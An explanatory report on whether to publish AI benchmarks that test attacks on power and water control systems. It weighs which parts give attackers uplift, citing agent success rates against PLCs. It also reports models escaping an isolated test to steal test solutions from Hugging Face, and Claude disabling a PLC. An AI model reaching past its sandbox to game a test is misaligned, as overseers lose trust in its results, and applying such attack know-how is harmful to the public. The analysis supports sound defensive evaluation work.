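# Publication norms for AI benchmarks that test attacks on critical infrastructure

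## What these benchmarks test and what publishing one means

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Some benchmarks measure whether an AI system can attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants. Universities, security companies and government bodies have built such tests, and each must decide whether to put its test online, share it with vetted people, or keep it private.

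Deciding whether to publish one of these benchmarks is awkward because a realistic test of attack skill contains attack material. How much it contains depends on how industrial equipment receives commands and how the test works.

### How an industrial control system works

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, sensors, software and operator screens that run an industrial process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

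Suppose a pump fills a tank of drinking water. An operator sees on a screen that the tank is 60% full and raises the target level to 70%. The screen's software sends the new target across the plant network to the PLC, which stores it. The PLC repeats a short cycle that *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as an "input-compute-output scan". In each scan, it reads the level sensor, runs its control program using the stored values and the operator's settings, and sends commands to the equipment. On the first scan after the operator's change, the level is too low, so the PLC starts the pump. As the water rises, the sensor reading changes, and many scans later the PLC stops the pump. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the readings on which the next command depends.

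An intruder who reaches the plant network may also be able to send the PLC a number, but that is often not enough to do harm. One PLC may store the command that runs a pump under a name and another only under a number, so the intruder has to work out what to change. The PLC may accept a change that does not affect the process, or its control program may overwrite the change. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that a test that stops once the PLC has accepted a command can misjudge the physical risk.

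In an office network, security staff worry a great deal about stolen data. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) explains that in operational technology (OT), availability, physical safety and continuous reliability come before confidentiality. A stolen record of tank levels does little damage, but a pump that stops can leave a town without water. The paper focuses on digital substations, where networked devices protect and switch high-voltage equipment. A successful attack there could set off cascading blackouts or destroy transformers.

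Industrial systems are also fragile. Unexpected network traffic can disrupt them, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Testing and upgrading carry a similar risk, and many operators are short of staff and money.

### How an offensive evaluation suite works

An offensive evaluation suite is a set of tasks, test targets and scoring rules that measures how well an AI system can carry out cyberattacks. Most suites test AI agents, which are models that use software tools and adjust their actions based on the results.

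CritBench is a fairly simple example. Each of its 81 tasks is a file containing background instructions, an objective, details of the environment and the criteria for success. Thirty tasks ask questions about a substation's configuration files, and another 30 ask about recorded network traffic. An agent can answer these 60 without touching a device. The other 21 require it to act on a live, simulated device, for instance by switching a circuit breaker over the network.

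Some targets are more realistic than others. Keppler and colleagues imitate substation devices in software. Zhou and colleagues bought real PLCs from four manufacturers and connected each to a simulated process, such as a heated vessel or a set of linked tanks. The controller and its network traffic are real, but no real tank can overflow. A cyber range is a broader target, a simulated network in which an AI agent can attempt an attack of many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes tests on an industrial range of seven steps and a corporate one of 32.

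To reach any of these targets, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. CritBench's scaffold includes ready-made functions for reading from and writing to substation devices. PLCBench's scaffold provides only general programming tools and public software libraries, which the agent has to configure for the target controller.

An attempt then runs as a loop. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In CritBench the loop ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its allotted time or text. In PLCBench the agent has at most 100 actions and one hour. The full record of what the AI system did during an attempt is called its trajectory. Models do not behave identically each time, so researchers repeat the attempts. Zhou and colleagues ran each of five models three times on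 every pairing of four PLCs with four processes, for a total of 240 attempts.

Evaluators score attempts against an answer key, which may contain reference solutions, working exploits or secret values. For a question about a file, the CritBench software compares the agent's answer with the expected text. For a live task, it checks the state of the simulated device through a separate channel, so an agent cannot pass just by claiming that a breaker opened.

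PLCBench has six stages:

- finding the PLC's service on the network;
- reading data from it;
- writing data to it;
- changing a value that the process actually uses;
- holding the process in a warning state for five seconds;
- holding it in the full target state for 30 seconds.

Agents reached the last stage in 75 of the 240 attempts. Before the attempts began, the researchers ran their own attack script on each pairing to confirm that the objective was achievable. Without that check, failures caused by a faulty test setup could be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

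Some ranges have no prepared solution. AISI, for example, planted no route to compromise in the simulated network used in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The first successful trajectory in such a range is also the first worked solution, and the range's makers have to treat it as one.

Few suites score the harm that an agent does along the way. A student pilot at Stanford University, Ho, in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, does so for a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. (Penetration testing is authorised attack on a system in order to find its weaknesses.) Every 20 seconds an automatic checker tests whether the target still works and, for the plant, whether chemical levels are safe. Two scores follow:

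availability = checks passed ÷ total checks

risk management = 1 ÷ (1 + L)

Here L is a weighted total of harmful events, such as unsafe changes to the plant. The second score is 1 when there are no such events and falls towards zero as they accumulate. On the water plant, Anthropic's Claude Haiku found eight of the ten known weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks during the run. The other three models found one or two weaknesses each, and the plant passed every check. Each model had only one run, so these results can't rank the models, but they do show why counting the weaknesses found is a poor way to summarize how an AI system behaves around industrial equipment.

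### Why developers and governments want these tests

A model that helps a defender find and patch flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives this as a reason for managing cyber risk through formal frameworks. In these documents, firms set out how they intend to handle severe risks from their most capable models. A developer cannot apply such a framework without measuring what its model can do. The measurement is most useful before release, while the developer can still add safeguards, limit access or delay the release. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are available for download, nobody can recall them.

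The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) presents Stormbreaker, a testbed that the department built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Infrastructure operators can use it to learn how well AI supports defensive work and how an adversary might use AI. The same model may succeed or fail depending on its instructions, its tools and the system it is tested on. A fixed list of tasks can miss this, so Stormbreaker's users vary one component at a time or make a scenario harder until the model fails.

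A benchmark score does not by itself measure how dangerous a model is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. The difference is called uplift, meaning how much a given tool or piece of information adds to what an attacker could already do. CritBench, PLCBench and the Stanford pilot run AI agents alone, so they show what an agent can do but not how much a particular attacker would gain from it.

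The gap between a benchmark score and a real attack is widest for the worst outcomes. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers an attack causing $100 billion in damage. That much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The analysis found no single narrow technical bottleneck to such an attack. If that is right, no one benchmark suite can show a developer that the attack has become possible, because a good score on substation tasks is evidence about only one part of a long operation.

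### Open, gated and withheld release

The makers of a suite can treat any part of it in one of these ways:

- open release: anyone may download the material;
- gated release: only approved people may obtain or run the material, under stated conditions;
- withheld: the material stays with its makers, who publish at most results or descriptions.

One suite can mix all three, in which case there is no single answer to whether the benchmark is public. For example, a university team that has built a simulated water plant could post the scoring rules and the easier tasks online, let approved utilities run the full simulation on the university's servers, and keep the working attacks to itself.

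PLCBench already combines two of the three. It announces an open release of the framework, the process models, the scoring definitions, cleaned-up prompts and the outcome of each attempt. It will withhold runnable attack scripts, exact successful command sequences and complete trajectories against specific targets.

Withholding a benchmark's answer key also takes some effort, because a key stored on a networked computer is exposed if someone breaks into that computer. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained test solutions.

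Companies tend to publish findings and say little about the tests. Frenos, an industrial security company, gave models information about potential targets and had them plan attacks. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, used an isolated OT laboratory, where AI models moved physical equipment (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). "Not stated" in the table means that the source in the second column leaves the point unclear.

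| Suite | Described by | Target | Size | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench | Keppler and colleagues | Simulated digital substation | 81 tasks | Open: authors link to public code |
| PLCBench | Zhou and colleagues | Four real PLCs, four simulated processes | 16 pairings, 240 attempts | Mixed: partial open release announced, working attacks withheld |
| AISI industrial range | AISI | Simulated ICS | 7 steps | Results published; release of the range not stated |
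| Frenos planning test | Sabin | Attack planning against industrial systems | Nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 full attack plans | Results published without model names; release of the tasks not stated |
| Stanford pilot | Ho | Simulated water-treatment plant and a business website | 2 scenarios | Open: author links to public code and results |
| Stormbreaker | US Department of Energy | Power systems and OT environments | Not stated | Enquiries by email; access terms not stated |
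| Booz Allen laboratory test | Townsend | Isolated OT laboratory | 8 scenarios | Results published; release not stated |

Related projects that are not test suites can also leave their makers with tools and attack records to publish or keep private. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water-treatment plant. Anthropic presents this work as a way to help defenders rehearse faster. Kellerer et al. (2026) evaluated attacks generated with their own agent framework, GridStratLLM.

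### The publication problem

A score is hard to use if nobody else can check it. In the Frenos test, three of the ten models produced successful attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Without the tasks, an outsider cannot tell whether the models were very capable or the questions were easy. The scaffold also affects the score. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have improved the results. To check a score like this properly, another team would need the tasks, the scaffold, the scoring rules and at least some of the trajectories.

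Those parts might also interest an attacker. Zhou and colleagues say of their own work that an open benchmark can help defenders measure capability and compare protections, but that the same prompts, tool descriptions and process models could make an attack workflow easier to assemble.

A suite could also be used to train a model to attack. AI development favours skills that are easy to validate, as CSIS notes, because a developer can run many attempts and reinforce whatever succeeds. A good suite provides the tasks, self-resetting target and automatic scoring that this process needs. Physical equipment slows the process, since the 240 attempts on real PLCs took 118 hours of controller time, about half an hour each. The software-only version that Zhou and colleagues plan to release avoids this limit because anyone could run many copies at once. However, it uses one communication protocol,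 while the four real controllers use four, so skill gained on it might carry over only partly.

With an ordinary software flaw, researchers can tell the manufacturer, wait for a fix and then publish. PLCBench has no such fix to wait for, because its agents used documented functions of the controllers. It claims no new vulnerability and does not rely on an embargo or on coordination with vendors as a safeguard. CSIS advises developers to disclose enough about their methods for auditors, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. This advice is reasonable but hard to apply to a suite as a whole, because the same prompt file or trajectory may serve as both evidence for auditors and instructions for attackers.

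## Sorting a benchmark's parts by what an attacker could reuse

To publish the evidence in an offensive evaluation suite without the attack instructions, a team has to list the suite's parts and ask whether an attacker could use each one outside the laboratory.

### Listing the parts

Take a simulated water plant in which an AI agent has to overfill a tank. The suite would consist of:

- task texts: the background, the goal and any hints;
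- a target environment: the simulated tank, its controller and the network between them;
- a scaffold and tools: the software that runs the agent, with any ready-made functions for communicating with controllers;
- an answer key: the expected answers, or a script that overfills the tank;
- scoring code: the rules that decide whether an attempt has succeeded;
- trajectories: the records of what each agent did;
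- results: the scores.

Whether an attacker could reuse a part depends largely on how specific it is to the benchmark's own equipment. A memory address in the team's own controller program is useless at another plant, where the engineers have arranged the memory differently. A function that changes a setting through a standard industrial protocol can work on any device that uses the protocol and accepts the command. The part's usefulness to an attacker also depends on how easily someone could rebuild it from public material and which obstacle it removes. An intruder who cannot get a controller to respond needs different help from one who can change its settings but does not know how the process will react.

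The list has to break individual files into their parts. In CritBench, Keppler and colleagues define the correct answer to a task in the same specification as its prompt, so anyone who publishes the task files unchanged also publishes the answer key. The system prompt in PLCBench includes short notes on particular software libraries, and these notes are part of the tools.

A team deciding what to publish could estimate how much a part it is worried about adds for a given model and target by running the attempts with and without that part. Stormbreaker, the US Department of Energy's testbed, similarly lets users vary one component of a test at a time. CritBench includes a with-and-without comparison for its tools, and PLCBench includes one for information about the physical process.

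### What CritBench's tools add

Keppler and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) and two models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5) on the 81 digital-substation tasks. Overall accuracy, averaged over three runs, ranged from 43.3% for GPT-5 nano to 86.4% for GPT-5.1.

They also compared runs with and without CritLayer, the scaffold's set of ready-made tools. Without it, an agent works almost entirely through shell commands and has to get the details of each industrial protocol right by itself. CritLayer gives the agent functions that read a value, change a setting or send a message, and that return a structured reply. Success rose from 58.1% without CritLayer to 77.8% with it.

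Those two figures come from the paper's text. In the paper's table of results by model, the simple mean of the five models rises from 65.3% to 83.4%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the gains are similar (19.7 percentage points in the text and 18.1 in the table). The figures below come from the table, with means calculated the same way.

| Model | Live tasks, no tools | Live tasks, with tools | All tasks, no tools | All tasks, with tools |
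|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |
| Mean | 41.0% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |

The tools helped most on the 21 live tasks, in which the agent has to act on a simulated device. The mean nearly doubled on those tasks, but rose only from 70.0% to 76.7% on the 30 tasks about recorded network traffic and from 77.5% to 92.8% on the 30 about configuration files.

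Every model had the same questions with and without the tools, so the questions cannot explain the gain. Both downloadable models did better on the live tasks with the tools than GPT-5.1 did without them. This suggests that someone who already has a middling model could gain more by taking only the tools from CritBench than by taking only the task texts.

The weakest model gained the least on the live tasks, at 17 points, while Qwen3.5 gained 57. A tool is little help to a model that cannot work out when to use it. GPT-5.1 gained 38 points, which brought it close to the maximum score. Each of the 21 live tasks is worth nearly five points, so small differences between models mean little.

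Keppler and colleagues write that agents did badly on the most harmful live tasks, such as disabling a protection function. This can hardly be true of GPT-5.1 with the tools, which scored 98.1% on the live tasks overall. A reader who relied only on the paper's discussion would underestimate the tools.

These gains may not carry over to a real substation, because the targets are emulations built with public software libraries. Keppler and colleagues chose emulation for safety and so that others could repeat the tests, and they acknowledge that it cannot replace the manufacturers' own firmware. A tool that opens a breaker in CritBench has worked against open-source software, but a relay in service might reject the same message or expect different settings. The same team built both the tools and the tasks, so some of the improvement may come from a close fit between the two.

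A competent programmer could also write similar functions using public libraries for these protocols. CritLayer would save an attacker that programming work, but the saving shrinks as models get better at writing code themselves.

### The rest of CritBench

The task texts mostly state goals, such as finding a device's settings or changing a protection threshold. Keppler and colleagues match them to MITRE ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, a public catalogue of attack techniques, so the goals are already public. A few of the live tasks also begin with the first step to take. These texts need closer review than those that only state a goal, because they already contain part of a plan.

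The answer key is less sensitive than it sounds. For the file and traffic tasks, it contains facts such as the number of devices of a certain type. For the live tasks, it contains the state the simulated device should end up in, but not the commands that would put it there. Running GPT-5.1 once on all 81 tasks would also rebuild most of the key for a few dollars, since a typical attempt cost about three cents and the model gets about 95% of the tasks right when it has the tools. Publishing the key would still harm the test somewhat, because models could learn the answers.

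Keppler and colleagues describe the configuration files as coming from real hardware. Files of this kind record how a substation's network is laid out. If a file came from a working substation rather than a laboratory, it would show an attacker the layout of a real target. A team that used such a file would need the utility's permission and would probably need to publish an altered copy.

CritBench's code and evaluation scripts are on GitHub. The paper prints the objectives of 30 tasks and examples of the prompts, but does not discuss whether to release any of this. The group already knew about the dual-use problem. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), and KIT's *GenAI Cybersecurity for Energy Systems*, a page about the institute's research, calls the behaviour of language models in OT "strongly dual-use". Judging by the paper's own results, a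 stated reason to publish would have been most useful for the functions that change device settings.

### Where attacks succeed and fail in PLCBench

PLCBench gives agents far less help, with no ready-made functions for the particular controllers. Zhou and colleagues told the agent its goal, the controller's network address and what the process was, but not which protocol the controller used, which memory locations mattered or how the control program worked.

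Of the 240 attempts, 75 (31.3%) sustained the physical effect, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 made 38 of those in 48 attempts. It succeeded at least once on all 16 pairings of the four commercial PLCs with the four simulated processes, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of them. The other four models (Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) succeeded in 37 of their 192 attempts.

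The controllers differed a great deal. Each row in this table covers 60 attempts.

| Controller | Found the PLC's service | Read data from it | Sustained the physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 | 60 | 60 | 26 |
| Schneider M241 | 59 | 58 | 32 |
| Beckhoff CX2030 | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi R08CPU | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Most failures fall into two groups. In 98 attempts, the agent never read any data, nearly always on the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. Of the 142 attempts in which the agent could read data, 141 also wrote data, and 137 changed a value that the process uses. Another 62 attempts failed later, because the agent could not bring the process into the target state or keep it there while the control program counteracted its changes. Agents overfilled a single tank in 25 attempts. They succeeded in 11 attempts at a task with four linked tanks, where they had to raise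 one level and keep another in its normal range.

Connection settings would help an attacker with the first obstacle, and knowledge of the process would help with the second. Separating the two makes it easier to judge how useful each part of the suite would be to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the process would help.

In 90 further attempts on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, agents received richer process data, including intermediate physical readings, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. The memory locations and control program stayed hidden. Among the attempts that changed a process-linked value, 64.0% (57 of 89) went on to sustain the physical effect, compared with 44.2% (38 of 86) in 90 matching attempts from the main experiment. All agents could read from the controller in both sets of attempts.

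This result does not show that PLCBench's process models are dangerous to publish. Their equations describe tanks and heaters that exist only in software, and the four linked tanks are a well-known laboratory exercise described in 2000. The agents benefited from live readings of the process under attack, which an intruder would have to get from the real plant. The result is a much stronger reason for a benchmark team to be careful with recordings, drawings or settings that a utility has lent it than with these models.

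PLCBench's attacks start after an intruder has reached the controller's network, and the benchmark leaves out operators who might notice a tank's level rising and intervene. Even a complete copy of its attack material would cover only the last part of an operation against a working plant.

### What PLCBench plans to release and withhold

Zhou and colleagues plan to publish more than the framework, scoring code, process models, cleaned-up prompts and outcomes. The release also includes:

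- the case bindings, which record which memory locations in each laboratory controller carry which process values;
- edited timelines of representative attempts;
- a software-only version of the test, with the code to run it.

They will withhold attack scripts, successful command sequences, complete trajectories, passwords, live network addresses and the exact values that models wrote to the controllers.

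The team reasons that readers can check the scientific claims without the detail needed to replay a successful attack. Readers can recalculate the percentages from the outcome of every attempt, and they can use the scoring code and the software-only version to see how the test scores attempts. The team will review the material for secrets and replayable commands before publishing it.

The trajectories show the problem most clearly. Five raw transcripts contain almost a megabyte of text, including exact addresses, memory values and executable commands. Zhou and colleagues argue that printing them would turn the paper into a step-by-step operational record. They keep the originals private for audit. The edited versions are meant to keep the order of the actions, the type of tool used, the main evidence and the reason the attempt ended.

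This careful division treats each part of the suite separately. Whether it works depends on how much of the withheld material someone could recover from the published parts.

### Testing the PLCBench boundary

The paper already prints the system prompt in full, along with the four task prompts, the process equations, the control rules and the safety thresholds. Cleaning up the prompts for the later release will not change the versions readers already have.

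PLCBench's prompt tells the model that it is working in an authorised test facility and discourages it from giving up after an error. Someone could use similar wording when directing a model to attack a real plant. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failed attempts but did not test whether the wording made refusals rarer, so we don't know how much it would help an attacker.

The case bindings would be of almost no use to an attacker outside the laboratory, because another plant's control program would use different memory locations. During the test, however, they are among the most closely guarded information, because an agent that had them could skip most of its search for the right locations. If they were published, a future model that had seen them during training could score well on the same laboratory setups without having to explore them, so the team would have to change the memory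 layout to keep the test valid.

The software-only version is a harder case because anyone will be able to run it, and the limits on raw commands and successful trajectories do not apply to it. In the team's trials, all 60 attempts on this version changed a process-linked value, and 30 sustained the physical effect. Someone who downloads it and runs a model of similar strength can therefore expect to produce new successful trajectories within a few attempts. They could also use it to train a model.

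It is unclear how useful those trajectories would be against other equipment. The software controller uses the same protocol as the Schneider PLC, so some of the method should carry over to similar equipment. The exact commands would not, because they depend on the memory layout. For the other three controllers, the trajectories omit the step at which most agents failed on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi equipment, because the software version skips it.

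Withholding the command sequences does little to protect the public from an attacker with access to a model as strong as GPT 5.5, who could try to recover the sequences using a real controller. This would require a PLC that anyone can buy, a control program that an engineer could rewrite from the published rules, a simulated process and a capable model. Under those conditions, GPT 5.5 succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts on the Siemens controller, 11 of 12 on the Schneider, 9 of 12 on the Beckhoff and 6 of 12 on the Mitsubishi. Each attempt lasted at most an hour, and the median successful attempt took 38 actions.

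Withholding successful trajectories hinders weaker models more. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 made 72 attempts on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers and never obtained a valid reading. A successful trajectory would show them how to connect. Connection settings depend largely on the manufacturer's equipment, so they are more likely to be useful at another site than the values that overfilled one simulated tank. The experiment had only one controller of each type, so it cannot confirm this. The manufacturers' manuals may contain much of the same information, since the agents used documented functions.

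If the inference is right, a team that edits a trajectory should spend most of its effort on the opening steps, where the agent works out how to communicate with the controller. The later steps are more specific to one process, though they look more alarming because they contain the harmful act.

Zhou and colleagues call complicated protocols and missing target knowledge "eroding friction", meaning that they slow an agent down without reliably stopping it. Their decision to withhold commands has the same effect. The delay is worth having, particularly against people with weaker models, but it would be a mistake to expect the commands to stay secret.

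### Working attacks, plans and checkers

An "answer key" can be a record of what the right answer looks like, as in CritBench, or a script that carries out the attack, as in PLCBench. PLCBench's reference scripts were written with full knowledge of the memory layout and took from just under one minute to just under six minutes to reach the objective. They are the most directly harmful part of the suite, even though an attacker would have to rewrite them for any other control program.

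A written plan can help an attacker even if it contains no commands. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two scenarios of lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Some agents worked alone, some wrote their own plan first, and some followed a plan written by an expert. The agents with the expert's plan completed more of the tasks. The findings are preliminary and do not concern industrial controllers, but they are a reason to be cautious with edited timelines. A timeline that keeps the order of the steps and the reason each one worked may still serve as a plan after an editor has removed the commands.

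Scoring code usually depends on the laboratory setup. CritBench's live scoring reads the simulated device's state through a side channel that a real relay does not have. PLCBench's evaluator needs captured network traffic, the case bindings and an independent record of the process. An attacker at a real plant would have no obvious use for either benchmark's scoring code.

A checker that examines the attack itself is more portable. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) audited 883 PLC attack scripts that language models had generated in an earlier project. Their program checks, without running a script, whether it uses a software library suited to the intended manufacturer's equipment. In 180 scripts (20.4%), it found a library with no documented support for that manufacturer. The rate was 14.2% on a stricter count that excluded scripts with more than one possible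 target and required the script to use the library for communication.

The checker was meant for defenders, but an attacker could run it to find and correct the same mistakes. Rashid and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier claim that an adversary would gain nothing from their work. They still judged publication worthwhile on balance. They release the checker's data, the evidence behind it and the processing code, but not executable attack scripts or tools for live controllers.

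That division seems reasonable. Which library suits which manufacturer was already public, and the program covers only 7 of 24 common industrial packages. A script that passes may still fail for many other reasons. Still, the case shows that a team should consider what someone whose attack does not yet work could learn from its scoring code.

Scores reveal the least, but they still contain some useful information. An attacker could learn from PLCBench's results which model to choose and which of the four controllers agents struggled with most. Frenos, by contrast, published its planning results without model names. The same details are valuable to defenders. Zhou and colleagues draw on the stages where attempts failed when suggesting where protection might work, for example by limiting which settings each connection can change.

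### Reuse value and research value

The table summarizes these cases, and its ratings are judgements. Experiments have varied only the tools, the process data and the action plan, and none measured what a human attacker would gain. Some parts appear twice because their contents can differ so much.

| Part | Use outside the laboratory | Value to an attacker | Value to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
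| Task texts that state a goal | The goal is usually public already | Low | High: they show what a score measures |
| Task texts that set out steps | Can serve as a partial plan | Medium | High |
| Simulated target | Practice and training | Low for a direct attack, higher for practice | High: others can repeat the test |
| Data from a working plant | Describes a real target | High | Medium: invented data can often replace it |
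| General scaffold | Works widely, but similar software is public | Low | High: scores depend on it |
| Ready-made functions that change device settings | May work on equipment with the same protocol | Medium to high, less for strong models | High: they can change scores greatly |
| Answer key with expected answers | Almost none | Low | Medium: useful for checking, but publication can spoil the test |
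| Answer key with working attacks | Needs adapting to another control program | High | Medium: it proves that a task is possible |
| Scoring code that reads the laboratory's state | Little, apart from training | Low for a direct attack | High: others can check the verdicts |
| Scoring code that checks an attack script | Can help correct mistakes | Low to medium | High |
| Complete trajectories | Connection steps may carry over | Medium to high | High: they show how an attempt succeeded or failed |
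| Results by model and stage | Help in choosing a model or target | Low | High |

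## Estimating how much publication helps an attacker

Even if part of a benchmark is useful to an attacker, publishing it may help them very little because the same help is available elsewhere. A team deciding what to release therefore has to estimate how much publication would add to what attackers can already get.

### Marginal uplift

This difference is the benchmark's marginal uplift. It compares an attacker who has the benchmark with the same attacker who has only public manuals, existing exploits and current AI models:

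marginal uplift = P(success with the benchmark) − P(success without it)

The uplift from publishing a benchmark is the increase in an attacker's probability of causing a particular harm within a particular time. Suppose a criminal group has a 20% chance of disrupting a water plant within a month using manuals and a current model, and a 25% chance if it also has the benchmark. The uplift is 5 percentage points. A benchmark could also cut the work from four weeks to one without changing the probability, so a full estimate includes time and cost.

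How much publication helps depends on the attacker. CSIS describes money, expertise, staff and access as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. An attacker may already have some of these, and a new tool matters if it supplies a missing one. An engineer who has programmed PLCs for ten years gains nothing from a ready-made function for changing a PLC's settings, but someone who has only broken into office networks might gain a lot. CSIS advises evaluators to record which bottleneck a model removes, which human and physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability also helps defenders. CSIS wrote this advice for AI models, but it applies equally well to benchmarks.

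### When publication helps attack more than defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the developer. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

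The harm from publication depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what a team publishes. Working code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since experts could write their own after reading the paper.

How much publication benefits defenders depends on whether they learn something new, whether more people then work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists and how easily everyone can adopt it. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because a manufacturer can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to stop using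 master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building.

Many industrial controllers are like physical locks, which are harder to fix than software. If a programmable logic controller (PLC) accepts any correctly formed command, a small patch will not solve the problem. Its owner can put it behind a firewall, but someone has to do this at every plant. A benchmark that only demonstrates the weakness therefore helps defenders less than an ordinary software disclosure does.

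Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" An attacker's own ability to work something out is still relevant. A benchmark team may treat an answer key as less sensitive if a criminal's AI model can recreate it in an afternoon, but not merely because a rival university plans to publish a similar one.

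### Reusing the contents

The most direct way for publication to cause harm is for an attacker to use a file from the benchmark. This could be one of CritBench's ready-made tools, which nearly doubled agents' success on live tasks. A working attack would be more dangerous, but an attacker usually has to adapt it to a different target. In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an experiment that gives some idea of what this adaptation requires.

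Forescout's researchers had an exploit that let them run their own code on one PLC, and they wanted to make it work on a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Anthropic's Claude the old exploit, a copy of the new PLC's built-in software and access to the device itself. Claude's early attempts failed, and it succeeded only with a lot of help from an expert researcher, who steered it away from dead ends. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model use. When the team tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the PLC. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI.

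The experiment covered one exploit and one target, and the researchers did not repeat the work without AI for comparison. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at a time when stronger models existed, so the cost has probably fallen since. Even so, an exploit for one controller was far from ready to use on a closely related one.

Nearly all the effort went into getting any code to run on the new device, after which Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. This suggests that a benchmark team should worry more about publishing solutions for several related controllers than several variants for one. The figures do not apply to attacks like those in PLCBench, which use a controller's ordinary functions. Those attacks need less specialist work, so copying one saves an attacker less effort.

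Some teams limit direct reuse by choosing what to publish and when. *MobileCybench* (2026) has agents look for flaws in 13 mobile apps. Its team found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running the test. The team releases the apps and the checks that score an attempt, but withholds the agents' exploits and the logs of their runs. It will add the remaining reference flaws as developers ship fixes. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) uses old operating systems with long-known weaknesses in its practice networks, because few organisations are likely to use those systems now.

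Neither precaution works well for industrial equipment. There may be no fix to wait for, and plants keep old equipment in service for decades. The Siemens S7-300, one of the four PLCs in PLCBench, was designed in the 1990s. Attackers were targeting it, among other models, in August 2026, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the NSA, CISA, FBI and other US agencies.

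### Training a model on the tasks

An attacker could also use a suite's tasks and automatic scoring to train a model.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can gain in this way. They used 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a public teaching archive at Arizona State University. In these security puzzles, the solver has to find a secret string, called the flag, which proves success without anyone having to judge the attempt. A language model wrote the files needed to run each challenge, a job that can take an expert up to an hour.

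Two downloadable models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, then attempted the challenges and between them solved 274. The team kept at most two successful trajectories per challenge, 486 in all, and used them to train three sizes of another model, Qwen3. It tested the trained models on 323 challenges from three other benchmarks, after removing three overlapping challenges from the training set.

| Size of Qwen3 model | Success before training | Success after training | Gain in percentage points |
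|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 5.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 5.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 9.9 |

These are sizeable gains from so few examples, and the largest model's score was still rising almost linearly when the examples ran out. All three models remained weak by the standards of late 2026.

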